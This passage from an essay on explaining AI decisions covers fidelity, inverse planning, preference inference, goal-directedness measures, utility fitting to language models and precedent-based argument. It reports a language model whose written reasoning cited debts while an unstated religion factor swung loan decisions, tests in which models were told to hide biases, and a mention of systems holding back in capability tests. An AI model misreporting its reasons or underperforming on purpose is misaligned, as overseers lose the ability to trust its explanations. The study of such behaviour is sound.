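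Underdetermination is usually an obstacle to reconstruction, but it makes the Matchmaker possible. Several explanations can fit the same decision, so an unreadable one may have a readable counterpart. Baum and colleagues define an accurate explanation as one that cites the information the system used, which the counterpart need not do. They expect the two rules to deliver accuracy "or something close enough", but leave their account of what is close enough out of the paper. They also do not discuss what the Matchmaker should do if no readable candidate passes, as might happen with blagh.

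### The loan case with numbers

Suppose the lender's model refuses everyone who lives in district N and accepts everyone else. The employee, who doesn't know this, proposes the careful officer, who refuses whenever debts exceed 40% of income. The lender has ten decisions on file. The last column of the table adds a third rule, which refuses only people who both live in N and have debts above 40% of income.

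| Applicants | Model (district rule) | Officer (debt rule) | Joint rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four from N, debts above 40% | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| Five from elsewhere, debts below 40% | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| One from elsewhere, debts at 50% | Accepts | Refuses | Accepts |

The officer agrees with the model on nine applicants out of ten, so the debt rule has a fidelity of 90%. The rule is still the wrong reason for all four refusals, because the model ignores debts. If the applicant they disagree on had never applied, fidelity would rise to 100% only because the lender had less evidence, and the explanation would be just as wrong.

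The joint rule matches all ten decisions and is wrong too. With two yes-or-no facts about each applicant, there are four possible combinations, and the ten files cover three of them. Nothing on file shows what happens to someone from N with low debts, so two rules fit. Without the tenth applicant, four would fit: refuse for district, for debts, for both together, or for either. In general, if each file has *k* yes-or-no entries and the records cover *m* different combinations, the number of rules that fit every record is

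2^(2^*k* − *m*)

Ten entries allow 1,024 combinations. Even if the lender had seen 1,000 of them, more than 16 million rules would fit those cases. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) warns that explanations which fit the observed data equally well can diverge arbitrarily on new data. Most of the 16 million rules would look absurd, and a Confabulator that imagines a sensible agent would never propose them. This makes the search manageable but also excludes the right answer if the model has learned something no sensible lender would believe.

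Explanatory equivalence rules out the debt rule once the tenth applicant is on file, since a rule that requires refusal cannot explain an acceptance. With only nine files, a Matchmaker that checked only the records would let the debt rule through. But explanatory equivalence, as worded, covers any input, including applications nobody has submitted, so the debt rule violates it even when the records do not show this.

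The rule as worded also allows empty explanations. "The officer refuses anyone who seems a bad risk" can explain any decision, so it can explain every decision that the actual explanation can. To exclude such explanations, the rule must also require that the Best Explanation cannot explain outputs the system would never give. The word "equivalence" suggests that Baum and colleagues intended this.

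Even if an imagined officer's decisions matched the system's on every possible application, they wouldn't establish the officer's goal, which can matter morally. Suppose two officers refuse everyone from N, one because he wants to keep the local ethnic group from borrowing and the other because he believes that people there rarely repay. An applicant from N has a much stronger complaint against the first officer.

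The permissibility rule is meant for such differences. If refusing people for living in N is impermissible and refusing them for high debts is permissible, the debt explanation breaks the rule, even with nine files and a fidelity of 100%. But the Matchmaker can apply the rule only if the actual explanation is known to be impermissible. Someone must therefore have already found the district in the Extractor's unreadable record, and that person has little need for the employee's guess.

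A wrong explanation can also have the same moral status as the model's own rule. The joint rule is impermissible too, because it refuses indebted people from N while their equally indebted neighbours across the boundary get loans. It also matches all ten files, so it passes both tests on the available evidence. An applicant from N who received this explanation might reasonably pay off their debts and apply again, and the model would still refuse them.

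The lender settles the matter by changing a file. It takes one of the four refused applicants, whose debts are 60% of income, changes only the district in the file, and reruns the model. The model now accepts the applicant, although the officer would still refuse. The altered file combines the same two facts as the tenth applicant's, but it is better evidence. The employee could dismiss the tenth applicant as an exception, perhaps someone with large savings, but the altered file lists the same savings as the one the model refused.

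This rules out the debt rule but not the joint rule, which would also accept the relocated applicant. The lender therefore needs to rerun the model with the applicant still in N but with debts cut to 20% of income. The joint rule would now accept, but the model still refuses. These two reruns complete the four combinations, and only the district rule fits them all. The result depends on changing everything in the file that reveals the district, such as a postcode or the name of the local branch. It also covers only the facts that someone thought to change.

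### Reasons for, reasons against and what cancels them

In the sorting example, Λ is a short list of comparisons. Such a list is not enough when a decision depends on weighing reasons on both sides. *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence* shows this with a case in which Herbert and the hiring system reach different results. Herbert puts April among the three best applicants because of her work experience, her excellent grades at Yale, her knowledge of a foreign language and her time working abroad. The system leaves her out of its top three without explanation.

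Herbert's reasons are good but not conclusive. The system's recommendation may reflect something he missed, or it may reflect a bias against April. He cannot tell which, so either decision would be arbitrary. The paper argues that there is little point in giving him recommendations without explanations, because a recommendation he already agrees with changes nothing and he has no way to use one he disagrees with.

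An explanation would show Herbert where he and the system differ. In a *disagreement of fact*, they have different information. For example, Herbert may wrongly believe that April has more relevant experience than the other applicants. He can check this in the files. In a *disagreement of relation*, they have the same facts but give them different roles or weights. One may treat a fact as a reason to hire April, while the other treats it as a reason against hiring her or as a modifier, which changes the force of another reason.

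A simple formula covers several modifiers. Let a reason have weight *a*, let *M* be 1 if the modifying fact is present and 0 if it is not, and let *k* be the strength of the modification. The reason then contributes

*a*(1 − *kM*)

to the score. If *k* = 1, the fact is a disabler, which cancels the reason. If *k* is between 0 and 1, it is an attenuator and only weakens the reason, and if *k* is negative, it is an intensifier. An enabler is a fact without which the reason would not count at all, so the contribution is *aM*. For the loan officer, a guarantor might attenuate high debts as a reason to refuse, while the discovery that the debts belong to someone else with the same name would disable them.

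In the Yale case, Herbert and the system both treat the bribe as a disabler of April's degree. But the system also subtracts *b* points for the bribe, while Herbert adds *c* points for her family's connections. So their scores differ by *b* + *c*, even if they agree on every fact and the worth of her degree. Once Herbert knows this, he can decide that the system overlooks the value of connections, or that the job should go to someone who got into a good university honestly. Either way, he knows what he is doing, which the paper considers necessary for holding him responsible.

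In another version of the dispute, the system has learned that people with all of April's qualifications tend to leave soon for better jobs. Each qualification is a reason to hire her, but the combination is a reason not to. Suppose that her grades, her foreign language and her time abroad add 2 points each, and that having all three subtracts 8. Her score is 6 − 8 = −2. If Herbert deletes any one of these from her file, the score rises to 4. Changing one entry at a time would convince him that the system counts each qualification against her. If he deletes a second qualification as well, the score falls to 2, which shows that each one helps on its own.

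A full explanation therefore has to state which facts counted for the recommendation, which counted against it, which modified other reasons, and how strong each was. If the system has thousands of inputs, Herbert could not use all this at once. The paper suggests giving him the most relevant reasons with their roles, and more if he asks, but leaves open how to decide which are most relevant.

The richer vocabulary also makes it easier to defend a wrong explanation. The employee could keep the debt rule by adding that large savings disable high debts as a reason to refuse. If the tenth applicant has large savings and the four refused applicants do not, fidelity rises from 90% to 100%. The new version sounds even more like a careful officer's reasoning, but it still omits the district. If the lender moves a refused applicant out of N, the model accepts them, although the revised rule still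 predicts a refusal.

### What researchers can build today

A Confabulator is now fairly easy to build. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, wrote one for choices between two texts. A language model reads pairs of texts, along with a record of which one a person or an AI system preferred, and proposes principles that would explain the choices, such as "select the more polite output". The program removes near-duplicates, has a language model apply each remaining principle to the pairs, and keeps those that best reproduce the recorded choices. It is looking for the list *c*, with at most *n* principles, that maximises

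agreement(*p*ₒ, *p*_M(*c*))

where *p*ₒ are the recorded choices and *p*_M(*c*) are the choices that a language model *M* makes when it follows *c*. This agreement is the same measure as fidelity.

In one experiment, the researchers reversed the choices in a standard dataset, so the model's own preferences matched only 27% of them. When it followed principles extracted from 65 pairs, the model matched 66% of the choices in pairs it had not seen. When the researchers did not test and filter the principles, the model did no better than chance on the reversed choices, so principles that only sounded reasonable were of little use.

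Findeis and colleagues acknowledge that several lists may explain the same choices equally well, and that they cannot show that the people who made the choices used any of them. Some of the lists included a preference for verbose or redundant answers, which the people choosing probably did not consciously follow. The researchers also warn that someone could pick whichever of the equally good lists supports a prejudice.

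In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) generated candidate reasons and tested them by changing the applications. A language model reads 30 applications, without the decisions, and proposes factors that might affect the outcome. The program then writes two versions of each application that differ in one factor, one emphasising it and the other playing it down, and submits both to the model under study. If the factor makes no difference, the model should approve only the first version about as often as it approves only the second. A statistical test measures how surprising any imbalance is, and its threshold becomes stricter as the number of proposed factors grows.

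One of their tests used 2,500 synthetic loan applications. Claude Sonnet 4, a language model from 2025, approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than otherwise identical applicants from the majority religion. In one pair, only a sentence about religion differed. The model's written reasoning treated the debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem in the refused version, and as outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness in the approved one. Anyone who read only the refusal would have found the debts a sensible explanation. Across the pairs in which the decision flipped, the model cited religion as a factor only 12.4% of the time.

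To check the program, the researchers instructed a model to favour or disfavour certain applicants without admitting it. The program found 34 of the 40 hidden biases. It is therefore a working substitute for part of the Matchmaker, and it needs no Extractor because it tests candidate reasons on the model's behaviour. But it cannot find a factor that nobody has proposed, and it does not infer a goal. Its result is also an average, so an applicant cannot tell from a shift of 3.7 points whether religion decided their own case. Rerunning their file once might not settle this either, because a language model can answer the same question differently each time.

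Arcuschin and colleagues leave users to judge whether a factor is permissible, so the program does not apply the Matchmaker's other rule. In 2017, Baum and colleagues proposed asking the Confabulator for explanations of a suspicious kind, such as bias against black applicants, and checking whether any of them match. An auditor can now do this by adding suspicious factors, such as the district in the loan case, to the list before the program runs its tests.

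The proposal only sketches the Extractor. Anyone with access to a network can record its activations, the numbers inside it as it processes an input, but turning them into reasons is harder. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe language models that other researchers have trained to answer questions about a network's activations. Ideally, such a tool would report that the lender's network had relied on the district. Instead, it may work out from the activations what the application said and then infer a likely explanation from that. Barez and colleagues report that this failure is severe and common in existing tools. An Extractor that works this way is a second Confabulator, so its agreement with the first is poor evidence that either is right.

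A Matchmaker that compares candidates with the network's internals can fail by being too flexible. Barez and colleagues cite a 2025 result that a sufficiently complex mapping can match any network, even one with random settings, to any account of how it works. Stricter standards do not guarantee a single answer either. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) examined small trained networks and found many different circuits (parts of the network that reproduce its behaviour), and several valid interpretations of each. Access to a model's internals can rule out some candidates, but more than one may remain.

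Reasons with weights and modifiers are easier to represent than to extract from an existing model. *Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability* (2019) proposes a graph of arguments that adds up the strengths of the reasons for each option. Addition cannot reproduce April's case, in which three good qualifications become a reason against her, but the framework allows designers to substitute another way of combining reasons. Tools that work on existing models do not recover such a graph. At best they show that a factor matters, and someone still has to work out its role by changing several factors at once, as with April's file.

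Another approach is to build reasons into a new system rather than extract them. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) does this for an agent that learns by trial and error. Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, place a separate module of explicit reasons around an AI agent of almost any design. The module contains facts, default rules that link a fact to an action it favours, and priorities between the rules. It determines which kinds of action are permissible, the agent chooses among them, and a guard blocks anything else. Early versions exist for trial-and-error learners and language models, but the researchers are still developing the full system.

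Their example of an AI therapist shows how much the explicit reasons can explain. One rule favours protecting private data, and another favours reporting a foreseeable risk of harm. The second has priority, so if a patient writes that they are going to the park to hurt themselves, the module requires a report and can state the reason. If the patient also asks the therapist not to intervene, a third rule favours respecting that wish. Neither this rule nor the reporting rule has priority over the other, so the module permits both options and leaves the choice to the agent. The rules show why each option was permissible, but if the agent is a neural network, they do not show why it chose one over the other.

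## Inferring goals from choices

Rerunning a model on altered files can show that a factor changed a decision, but not what goal the decision served. Psychologists and computer scientists have tried to compute goals by running mathematical models of planning in reverse.

### Running a planner backwards

*Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) begins with the example of a woman walking down a street who pauses, turns and runs back the way she came. She may be behaving erratically, she may have changed her mind about where to go, or she may have just posted a letter and be rushing to her next errand. Inverse planning means reasoning back from her actions to the beliefs and desires behind them.

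Their model needs a forward planner before it can reason backwards. They use a Markov decision process, which lists the possible situations, the actions available in each, and the results and costs of those actions. In their mazes, an agent can stay where it is or move in any of eight directions. A straight step costs 1 and a diagonal step √2, and the costs stop at the goal, so a rational agent takes the shortest path. The model also lets the agent stray from that path occasionally. Bayes' rule then reverses the planner:

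P(goal | actions, maze) ∝ P(actions | goal, maze) × P(goal)

Suppose a maze has a north exit and an east exit, and the agent steps north. An agent heading for the north exit would do this with probability 0.8, and one heading for the east exit with probability 0.1. If the observer thought both exits equally likely beforehand, the probability that the agent is heading for the north exit is now 0.8/0.9, or 89%. If the observer expected east because nine in ten earlier agents went to the east exit, that probability is only 0.08/0.17, or 47%. The most likely goal therefore depends on what the observer expected before the step.

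Baker and colleagues compared the model with the judgments of people who watched animated agents move through mazes, and found that the viewers' guesses about goals were approximately rational in this sense. Later models of this kind also infer preferences, costs and habits, according to *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind*. These findings are about how people interpret behavior. The animated agents had no goals of their own, so a match between the model and the viewers is evidence that an inferred goal is plausible, but not that it is faithful.

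Engineers call a closely related task inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell reversed the task by starting from a policy and looking for rewards that would make it the best one. They found that a large set of rewards usually qualifies. A reward of zero for everything always does, because it makes every policy equally good. To choose among the rest, they suggested preferring a reward under which the observed policy clearly beats the alternatives, but the system's real reward may not have that property.

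### The choice rule

Few agents pick the better option every time. Many models allow for this with a noisy-rational choice rule:

P(option) ∝ exp(β × *U*(option))

Here *U* is the option's utility, or how much the agent values it, and β measures how reliably the agent picks the better option. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows it almost always picks the best. If β is negative, it tends to pick the worse option. For two options, the rule becomes

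ln(P(A) / P(B)) = β × (*U*(A) − *U*(B))

Suppose a navigation app sends drivers along a fast road, A, on 73% of trips and along a quiet road, B, on the other 27%. Since ln(0.73/0.27) is about 1, β times the utility gap must be about 1. Many pairs of numbers satisfy this:

| β | *U*(A) − *U*(B) | What the imagined agent is like |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Prefers the fast road, with some errors |
| 2 | 0.5 | Prefers the fast road half as strongly, but chooses more reliably |
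| −1 | −1 | Prefers the quiet road and errs systematically |

All three agents choose the fast road 73% of the time. The difference between β = 1 and β = 2 doesn't matter when studying only one app, because utility has no natural unit. It does matter when comparing two apps, because the one that picks the fast road more often may value speed more or may just make fewer errors. The agent with β = −1 has the opposite goal, so an engineer who explained the app with this agent would expect a more reliable version to send drivers along the quiet road.

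More choices can test the rule without showing which agent is right. Suppose the app also chooses the quiet road over a gravel track, C, 73% of the time. The rule then predicts that it will choose A over C about 88% of the time, because the two gaps add up and 1/(1 + *e*⁻²) ≈ 0.88. The rule would be wrong for this app if the true figure were 60%, but a figure of 88% would still fit all three agents, each with a second utility gap, of 1, 0.5 or −1.

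### Goals and failures of rationality

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that the problem goes far beyond the sign of β. They wanted to know whether an AI system could learn what people want by watching them, but the argument applies to any decider. They split the decider into a reward function *R*, which stands for its goals, and a planner *p*, which turns rewards into behaviour and contains every bias and mistake. A pair (*p*, *R*) explains a policy π if

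*p*(*R*) = π

Even if an observer knows π completely, including what the decider would do in situations that have never come up, that knowledge doesn't rule out any reward, because for any *R* there is a planner that ignores *R* and outputs π.

The obvious remedy is Occam's razor, or preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair. By this measure, some absurd pairs are about as simple as an explanation can be:

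| Reward | Planner | What the pair implies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 for everything | Outputs π whatever the reward | The decider wants nothing |
| 1 for each action in π, 0 for any other | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | The decider wants to do exactly what it does |
| −1 for each action in π, 0 for any other | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | The decider hates everything it does |

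If a pair explains π, applying its planner to its reward gives π, so no such pair can be much simpler than π itself. Each absurd pair consists of only π and a few extra lines of code, so its complexity is within a small constant of the minimum, provided the programming language can express the basic operations briefly.

Another construction reverses any explanation, including a sensible one. Let −*p* be a planner that flips the sign of the reward before handing it to *p*. Then

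(−*p*)(−*R*) = *p*(*R*) = π

The new pair attributes the opposite goal to the decider, and its program is barely longer. Simplicity therefore can't distinguish someone who pursues a goal fairly well from someone who wants the opposite and fails in a consistent way. Armstrong and Mindermann also considered measures that count running time, but these did not remove the problem.

They argue, but do not prove, that the sensible explanation of human behaviour is more complex than the absurd ones. It would have to describe people's biases in detail. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and more so for chocolate than for wine. It would also need a standard for what counts as a mistake, and people's standards vary with culture and even with the order of the questions. The argument is persuasive when applied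 to humans. For a simple program, the sensible explanation might be as short as the absurd ones, but the observer would still have no reason to choose it over them.

Whether a model's output counts as a mistake depends on the goal an observer assigns to the model. One image classifier told wolves from huskies by the snow. When it labels a husky in the snow as a wolf, one observer can say it was looking for wolves and made a mistake, while another can say it was looking for snow and succeeded. More pictures won't settle the disagreement, because both observers can predict the same labels.

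### Assumptions and data that narrow the set

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about which goals are likely and what counts as approximately rational. The observer cannot learn these from observation alone. People often agree about one another's aims and mistakes, so they must already share many such assumptions.

A rational reconstruction makes a very strong assumption, which is that the imagined agent is rational. This rules out agents that reliably defeat their own purposes, such as a navigation app that hates drivers but keeps helping them. But it also means that the author has to explain systematic mistakes as the result of goals or beliefs. If a bug makes a lending model refuse everyone whose surname contains an accent, an author who insists on rationality has to invent a reason why the agent would refuse them.

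Extra data can be more useful under other assumptions. In 2021, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch showed how to identify the reward of an agent whose randomness follows a known rule. The observer has to see the agent pursue the same reward in sufficiently different environments, or with two different degrees of patience about future rewards. For example, an agent that keeps walking into a room may value the room or the food beyond it, and an observer could tell which by moving the food. The observer cannot learn the sign of β from these data, because the assumed rule already contains it.

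Tom Everitt and colleagues measure ability separately. They use controlled tests to estimate a system's abilities, calculate the best result it could achieve on a larger task with those abilities, and compare this with its actual result. If the system falls well short, lack of ability is a poor explanation. This partly replaces an assumption about reliability with evidence, although a system that also held back in the controlled tests would look less able than it is.

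A similar confusion between wanting and being able arises with self-driving cars. Montese (2026), in *Explaining Agent Intentions*, describes a car that brakes hard when another vehicle cuts in. The method uses driving records to build a graph of situations, with the probability of each action and its result:

P(*s*′, *a* | *s*) = P(*a* | *s*) × P(*s*′ | *s*, *a*)

In this formula, *s* is the present situation, *a* the action and *s*′ the next situation. People supply a list of possible desires, such as stopping at a stop sign. The car's "intention" to fulfil a desire is the total probability of all the paths from *s* that fulfil it. If the intention to avoid collisions is high and braking led to it, the method gives that intention as the reason for braking.

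Montese points out that a high value may mean the car's choices favour the outcome or that the outcome was easy to reach anyway. Work in progress therefore compares each intention with the highest value the car could have reached by choosing every action for that purpose. An intention of 0.3 looks weak if 0.9 was possible, but if 0.3 was the maximum, the car did all it could. The comparison removes the effect of difficulty, but it can't show whether a car that reached 0.3 out of 0.9 had other priorities or planned badly.

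Examining how an agent reaches a decision can sometimes reveal its goal when its behaviour fits more than one. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice holds a strong hand at poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and think she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and think from his confident play that his hand is better. These goals are exact opposites, but both lead her to call. If Alice were a program, reading its code could show which goal it had. The version that wanted money would estimate its chance of winning from the cards and call if it was above 50%, while the version that wanted to flatter Bob would estimate it from his behaviour and call if it was below 50%.

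This works only if a variable labelled "chance of winning" represents that chance. In ordinary code, a programmer chose the label and a reader can usually trust it, but the variables inside a neural network have no such labels.

### Does the agent description help at all?

An observer can fit a utility function to almost anything, including a falling stone, so a good fit does not show that talk of goals is useful. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, make the agent description compete with a mechanical one. A "device" reacts to its inputs according to a fixed set of responses, possibly with some randomness. An "agent" pursues a goal, also with occasional errors. If the two descriptions start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

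P(agent | behaviour) = *M*ₐ / (*M*ₐ + *M*_d)

where *M*ₐ is the probability of the behaviour averaged over all the agents considered, and *M*_d is the same average for devices. The averaging penalises a description that could have fitted almost anything, because it spreads its probability over many behaviours.

They tried this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device's move depends only on its last move and what is directly in front of it, which still allows about 280 trillion fixed sets of responses. An agent heads for one of the balloons. The likelihoods they report give these odds:

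| Movement | Better description | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|
| Circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 200 million to 1 |
| Straight to a balloon | Agent | 940 to 1 |
| To a balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | Agent | 98,000 to 1 |
| 100 random steps | Device | 12 to 1 |

The slow journey is better evidence of a goal than the direct one because the balloon was so hard to reach. We can therefore still recognise an inefficient agent as an agent.

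The verdict also depends heavily on which agents the observer considers, because even overwhelming odds show only which of the proposed descriptions is better. In another test, the triangle headed towards one balloon and then turned towards another. If agents had to keep the same goal throughout, the odds favoured the device description by about a trillion to one. When Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to change goals, the odds favoured the agent description by hundreds of trillions to one. A triangle that turned whenever it met a wall was classified as a device, but avoiding walls was not among the four goals considered.

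MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure how well a goal predicts behaviour. They take a utility function, find the β with which the choice rule best predicts what the system does, and compare this with random guessing. For a single choice among *n* options, the score is

max over β of E[ln P_β(choice) − ln(1/*n*)]

where E is the average over the system's actual choices. In their example, a mouse moves towards a piece of cheese 80% of the time, and the cheese is worth +1 to it and missing the cheese −1. The best β is ln 2, or about 0.69, which predicts the 80% exactly. The average log probability is then −0.50, against −0.69 for a coin toss, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always reaches the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options, and one that moves at random scores 0.

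Doubling the value of the cheese halves the best β and leaves the score unchanged. A mouse that avoids the cheese 80% of the time also scores 0.19, because the score measures how unlikely the behaviour is to be accidental. The navigation app scores about 0.11 for speed, and the three imagined agents behind its choices all have that same score. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could make the score negative for a system that does worse than chance. The sign would then show whether the mouse reaches the cheese, but not whether it was trying to.

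One of their experiments shows how the best-fitting goal can be wrong. An agent had to cross a grid to a goal area without going over a cliff, and the researchers enlarged the area from one square to as many as four. As the task became easier, an optimal agent's score for its true goal fell, because more policies did well and success was weaker evidence of trying. But when the researchers searched for the utility function that best predicted the behaviour, the score stayed high, because the agent always went to the nearest goal squares and so looked as if it wanted only those.

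The observer must also choose outcomes outside the system's own output. Any policy without randomness gets the maximum score for the goal of taking exactly the actions it takes, which is one of Armstrong and Mindermann's absurd pairs again. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think that scoring a language model on the text it writes would not be very informative. The score can also be misleadingly low if the observer leaves out the outcome the system actually pursues, and it may change in new situations.

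Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no measure of goal-directedness can be objective. They ask how to tell whether a tennis player's goal is to win the match or to win it by a certain margin. If two mice compete for the same cheese, each mouse's best move depends on what it expects the other to do, and the calculation soon becomes intractable. They conclude that a goal-directedness score describes only how well a formal model fits a system.

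Some of their examples are more damaging than others. In a maze without cheese, every movement scores zero for cheese-seeking, which is sensible. The tennis example is harder to answer, because a player who usually has easy wins provides evidence for both goals. Orseau and colleagues already accept part of the conclusion, since they present their probability as relative to an observer's assumptions. An explanation that cites an inferred goal is therefore much more informative if its author lists the rival goals and the mechanical description that were judged less probable.

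### Utilities fitted to language models

Language models can answer thousands of questions about what they prefer, so it is easy to fit utilities to their answers. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, did this for 23 models released by the end of 2024. They wrote 500 possible outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and a 10% fall in global poverty. They showed a model two outcomes at a time, asked which it would prefer, and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. They presented each pair in both orders, and for most experiments they asked each question ten times.

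They then gave each outcome a mean utility μ and a variance σ², and chose these numbers to fit the answers. Their choice rule uses a bell curve in place of the exponential:

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μₓ − μ_y) / √(σₓ² + σ_y²))

Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. A preference of 73% corresponds to Φ(0.61), so the means differ by 0.61 times the combined spread. As with β, only this ratio affects the prediction. The formula also assumes that a model tends to choose what it values more, so it excludes a model that consistently chooses against its values.

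The answers were far from random. If a model decided between each pair of three outcomes by coin toss, its preferences would form a cycle (*x* over *y*, *y* over *z* and *z* over *x*, or the reverse) a quarter of the time. In the largest models, cycles occurred less than 1% of the time. Utilities also predicted the answers of larger models better than those of smaller ones, and simple probes could estimate the utilities from the numbers inside the network. A model does not necessarily use the information that a probe can find, so the probe results are weaker evidence that the utilities produce the choices.

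Another test, by Mazeika and colleagues, was closer to inverse reinforcement learning. It used 20 situations in which a starting state, such as working hard, made a later one, such as promotion, more or less likely. The researchers looked for rewards on the final states that would explain the utilities of all the states. Such rewards fit the utilities of larger models well, as if the models valued the starting states as means to an end. The fit was much worse with unrealistic probabilities, where hard work made promotion less likely. This is better evidence of structured preferences than consistent rankings alone, since a ranking can be consistent without linking means to ends.

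The researchers tested whether the utilities predicted freer choices by asking open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a fire in a particular museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility just over 60% of the time. The utilities are therefore useful for prediction, but someone who treated them as the model's goals would have expected a different answer in more than a third of cases.

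The researchers also retrained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to share the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly. Its agreement with the assembly on new questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. It chose its highest-utility option on 36.6% of open questions before the retraining and 30.0% afterwards, so most of its freely stated choices did not follow the fitted utilities at either point.

Some models answered "A" whichever outcome came first, especially when they had no clear preference. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a way of expressing indifference when a question does not allow it. As evidence, they show that utilities predict new answers better after averaging over the two orders. But averaging turns "always A" into an even split, so it would improve the fit even if the model only had a habit of choosing "A". Offering "no preference" as a third answer would test the interpretation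 more directly.

The most striking results were the exchange rates. From the answers of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model of 2024, the researchers inferred that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. They fitted a curve for each country,

*U*(*N*) = *a* ln *N* + *b*

where *N* is the number of lives, and found the numbers at which two curves have equal utility. If both countries have the same *a*, the exchange rate is

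*N*₁ / *N*₂ = exp((*b*₂ − *b*₁) / *a*)

When *a* is small, the model's answers hardly depend on how many lives are at stake, so a slight difference in *b* between countries produces a large exchange rate. If *b* differs by 0.46, the rate is about 1.6 to 1 when *a* = 1 and about 10 to 1 when *a* = 0.2. The preference for one country is equally strong in both cases, but in the second the number of lives has little effect on the model's answers. An author who reports the rate as the goal of an imagined agent should therefore report *a* too.

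Mazeika and colleagues also note that the model may deny valuing one country's people above another's if asked directly. They take the pattern of its choices to show its real values. One could instead treat the denial as its considered view and the choices as errors, just as people often disown a bias that shows in their behaviour. The fitted utilities can't be used to choose between these readings, because the fitting procedure assumed that the choices express the model's values.

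## Building the reasons from past cases and rules

Lawyers can defend a decision without attributing a goal to the person who made it. They can argue that a court decided an earlier, similar case the same way and that the differences between the cases do not matter. Computer scientists have modelled such arguments since the 1980s, when Edwina Rissland and Kevin Ashley built HYPO, a program that generated arguments about trade secret cases. An employee who has to explain a loan refusal could argue the same way, citing the lender's earlier decisions.

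### Arguing from precedents

*A top-level model of case-based argumentation for explanation*, by Prakken and Ratsma, treats the cases in a black-box model's training data as precedents. The method works without access to the model's internals, using those cases with their recorded outcomes, the model's output for the new case, and a list of factors with the side each one favours.

A precedent forces an outcome in a new case if the new case is at least as strong for that outcome. Let *X* be the factors in a precedent with outcome *s*, and *F* the factors in the new case. A subscript *s* picks out the factors that favour *s*, and a subscript *o* those that favour the opposite outcome. The precedent forces *s* if

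*X*ₛ ⊆ *F*ₛ and *F*ₒ ⊆ *X*ₒ

The new case must have every factor that favoured the outcome in the precedent, and no factor against that outcome that the precedent lacked. Suppose the lender records three factors and has two precedents, Anna and Ben. The model has refused Carla.

| Applicant | High debts (for refusal) | Missed payment (for refusal) | Guarantor (for approval) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
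| Anna | Yes | No | No | Refused |
| Ben | Yes | No | Yes | Approved |
| Carla | Yes | Yes | Yes | Model refuses |

Anna's case does not force a refusal, because Carla has a guarantor. Without the guarantor, Anna's case would force one, because Carla has high debts, as Anna did, and has also missed a payment. Ben's case does not force an approval either, because Ben had not missed a payment.

The method then constructs a dialogue between a proponent, who defends the model's output, and an opponent:

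1. The proponent cites Anna, whom the lender refused because of high debts alone.
2. The opponent objects that Carla has a guarantor and Anna did not. The opponent can also cite Ben, who had high debts and a guarantor and got the loan.
3. The proponent answers the objection by arguing that Carla's missed payment cancels the benefit of the guarantor. This amounts to rewriting Anna's case as a refusal of someone with high debts, a missed payment and a guarantor.
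4. The rewritten case matches Carla's exactly, so the proponent can use it against the example of Ben too.

The opponent has no moves left and loses. A proponent may also argue that one factor substitutes for another. In a trade-secrets case, for example, bribing an employee can substitute for deceiving the owner, because both are questionable ways to obtain a secret.

The dialogue shows Carla that the precedents support her refusal only if a missed payment outweighs a guarantor, which she can dispute. If the model had approved her, the proponent would have cited Ben, and the opponent would have pointed to the missed payment. Carla has nothing in her favour that Ben lacked, so the proponent could only have insisted that the missed payment did not matter.

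The rules allow this empty reply. Prakken and Ratsma prove that the proponent can always win if there is a usable precedent and the rules provide some reply to every objection. This holds even when another precedent forces the opposite outcome. A win is therefore not evidence of how the model decided. They accept this and present the method as a way to justify an output using a different model, which may have nothing in common with the one that produced the output.

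They tested the method on records of mushrooms (edible or poisonous), telecom customers (stayed or left) and applicants to a master's programme (admitted or refused). Each case in turn served as the new case, with all the others as precedents.

| | Mushrooms | Customers | Admissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 8,124 | 7,032 | 500 |
| A precedent forces the recorded outcome | 99.8% | 91.5% | 92.0% |
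| Equally good precedents per case, on average | 82 | 77 | 106 |
| No precedent conflicts with the recorded outcome | 98.8% | 48.4% | 79.8% |

Forcing precedents are so easy to find in large data sets that the opponent rarely gets to point out a difference. Choosing among dozens of equally good precedents is also arbitrary, so a lender could pick whichever makes the refusal look most respectable. Precedents often conflict, too. In one case, the precedents required admitting a student because a weaker applicant had been admitted, but also rejecting the same student because a stronger applicant had been rejected.

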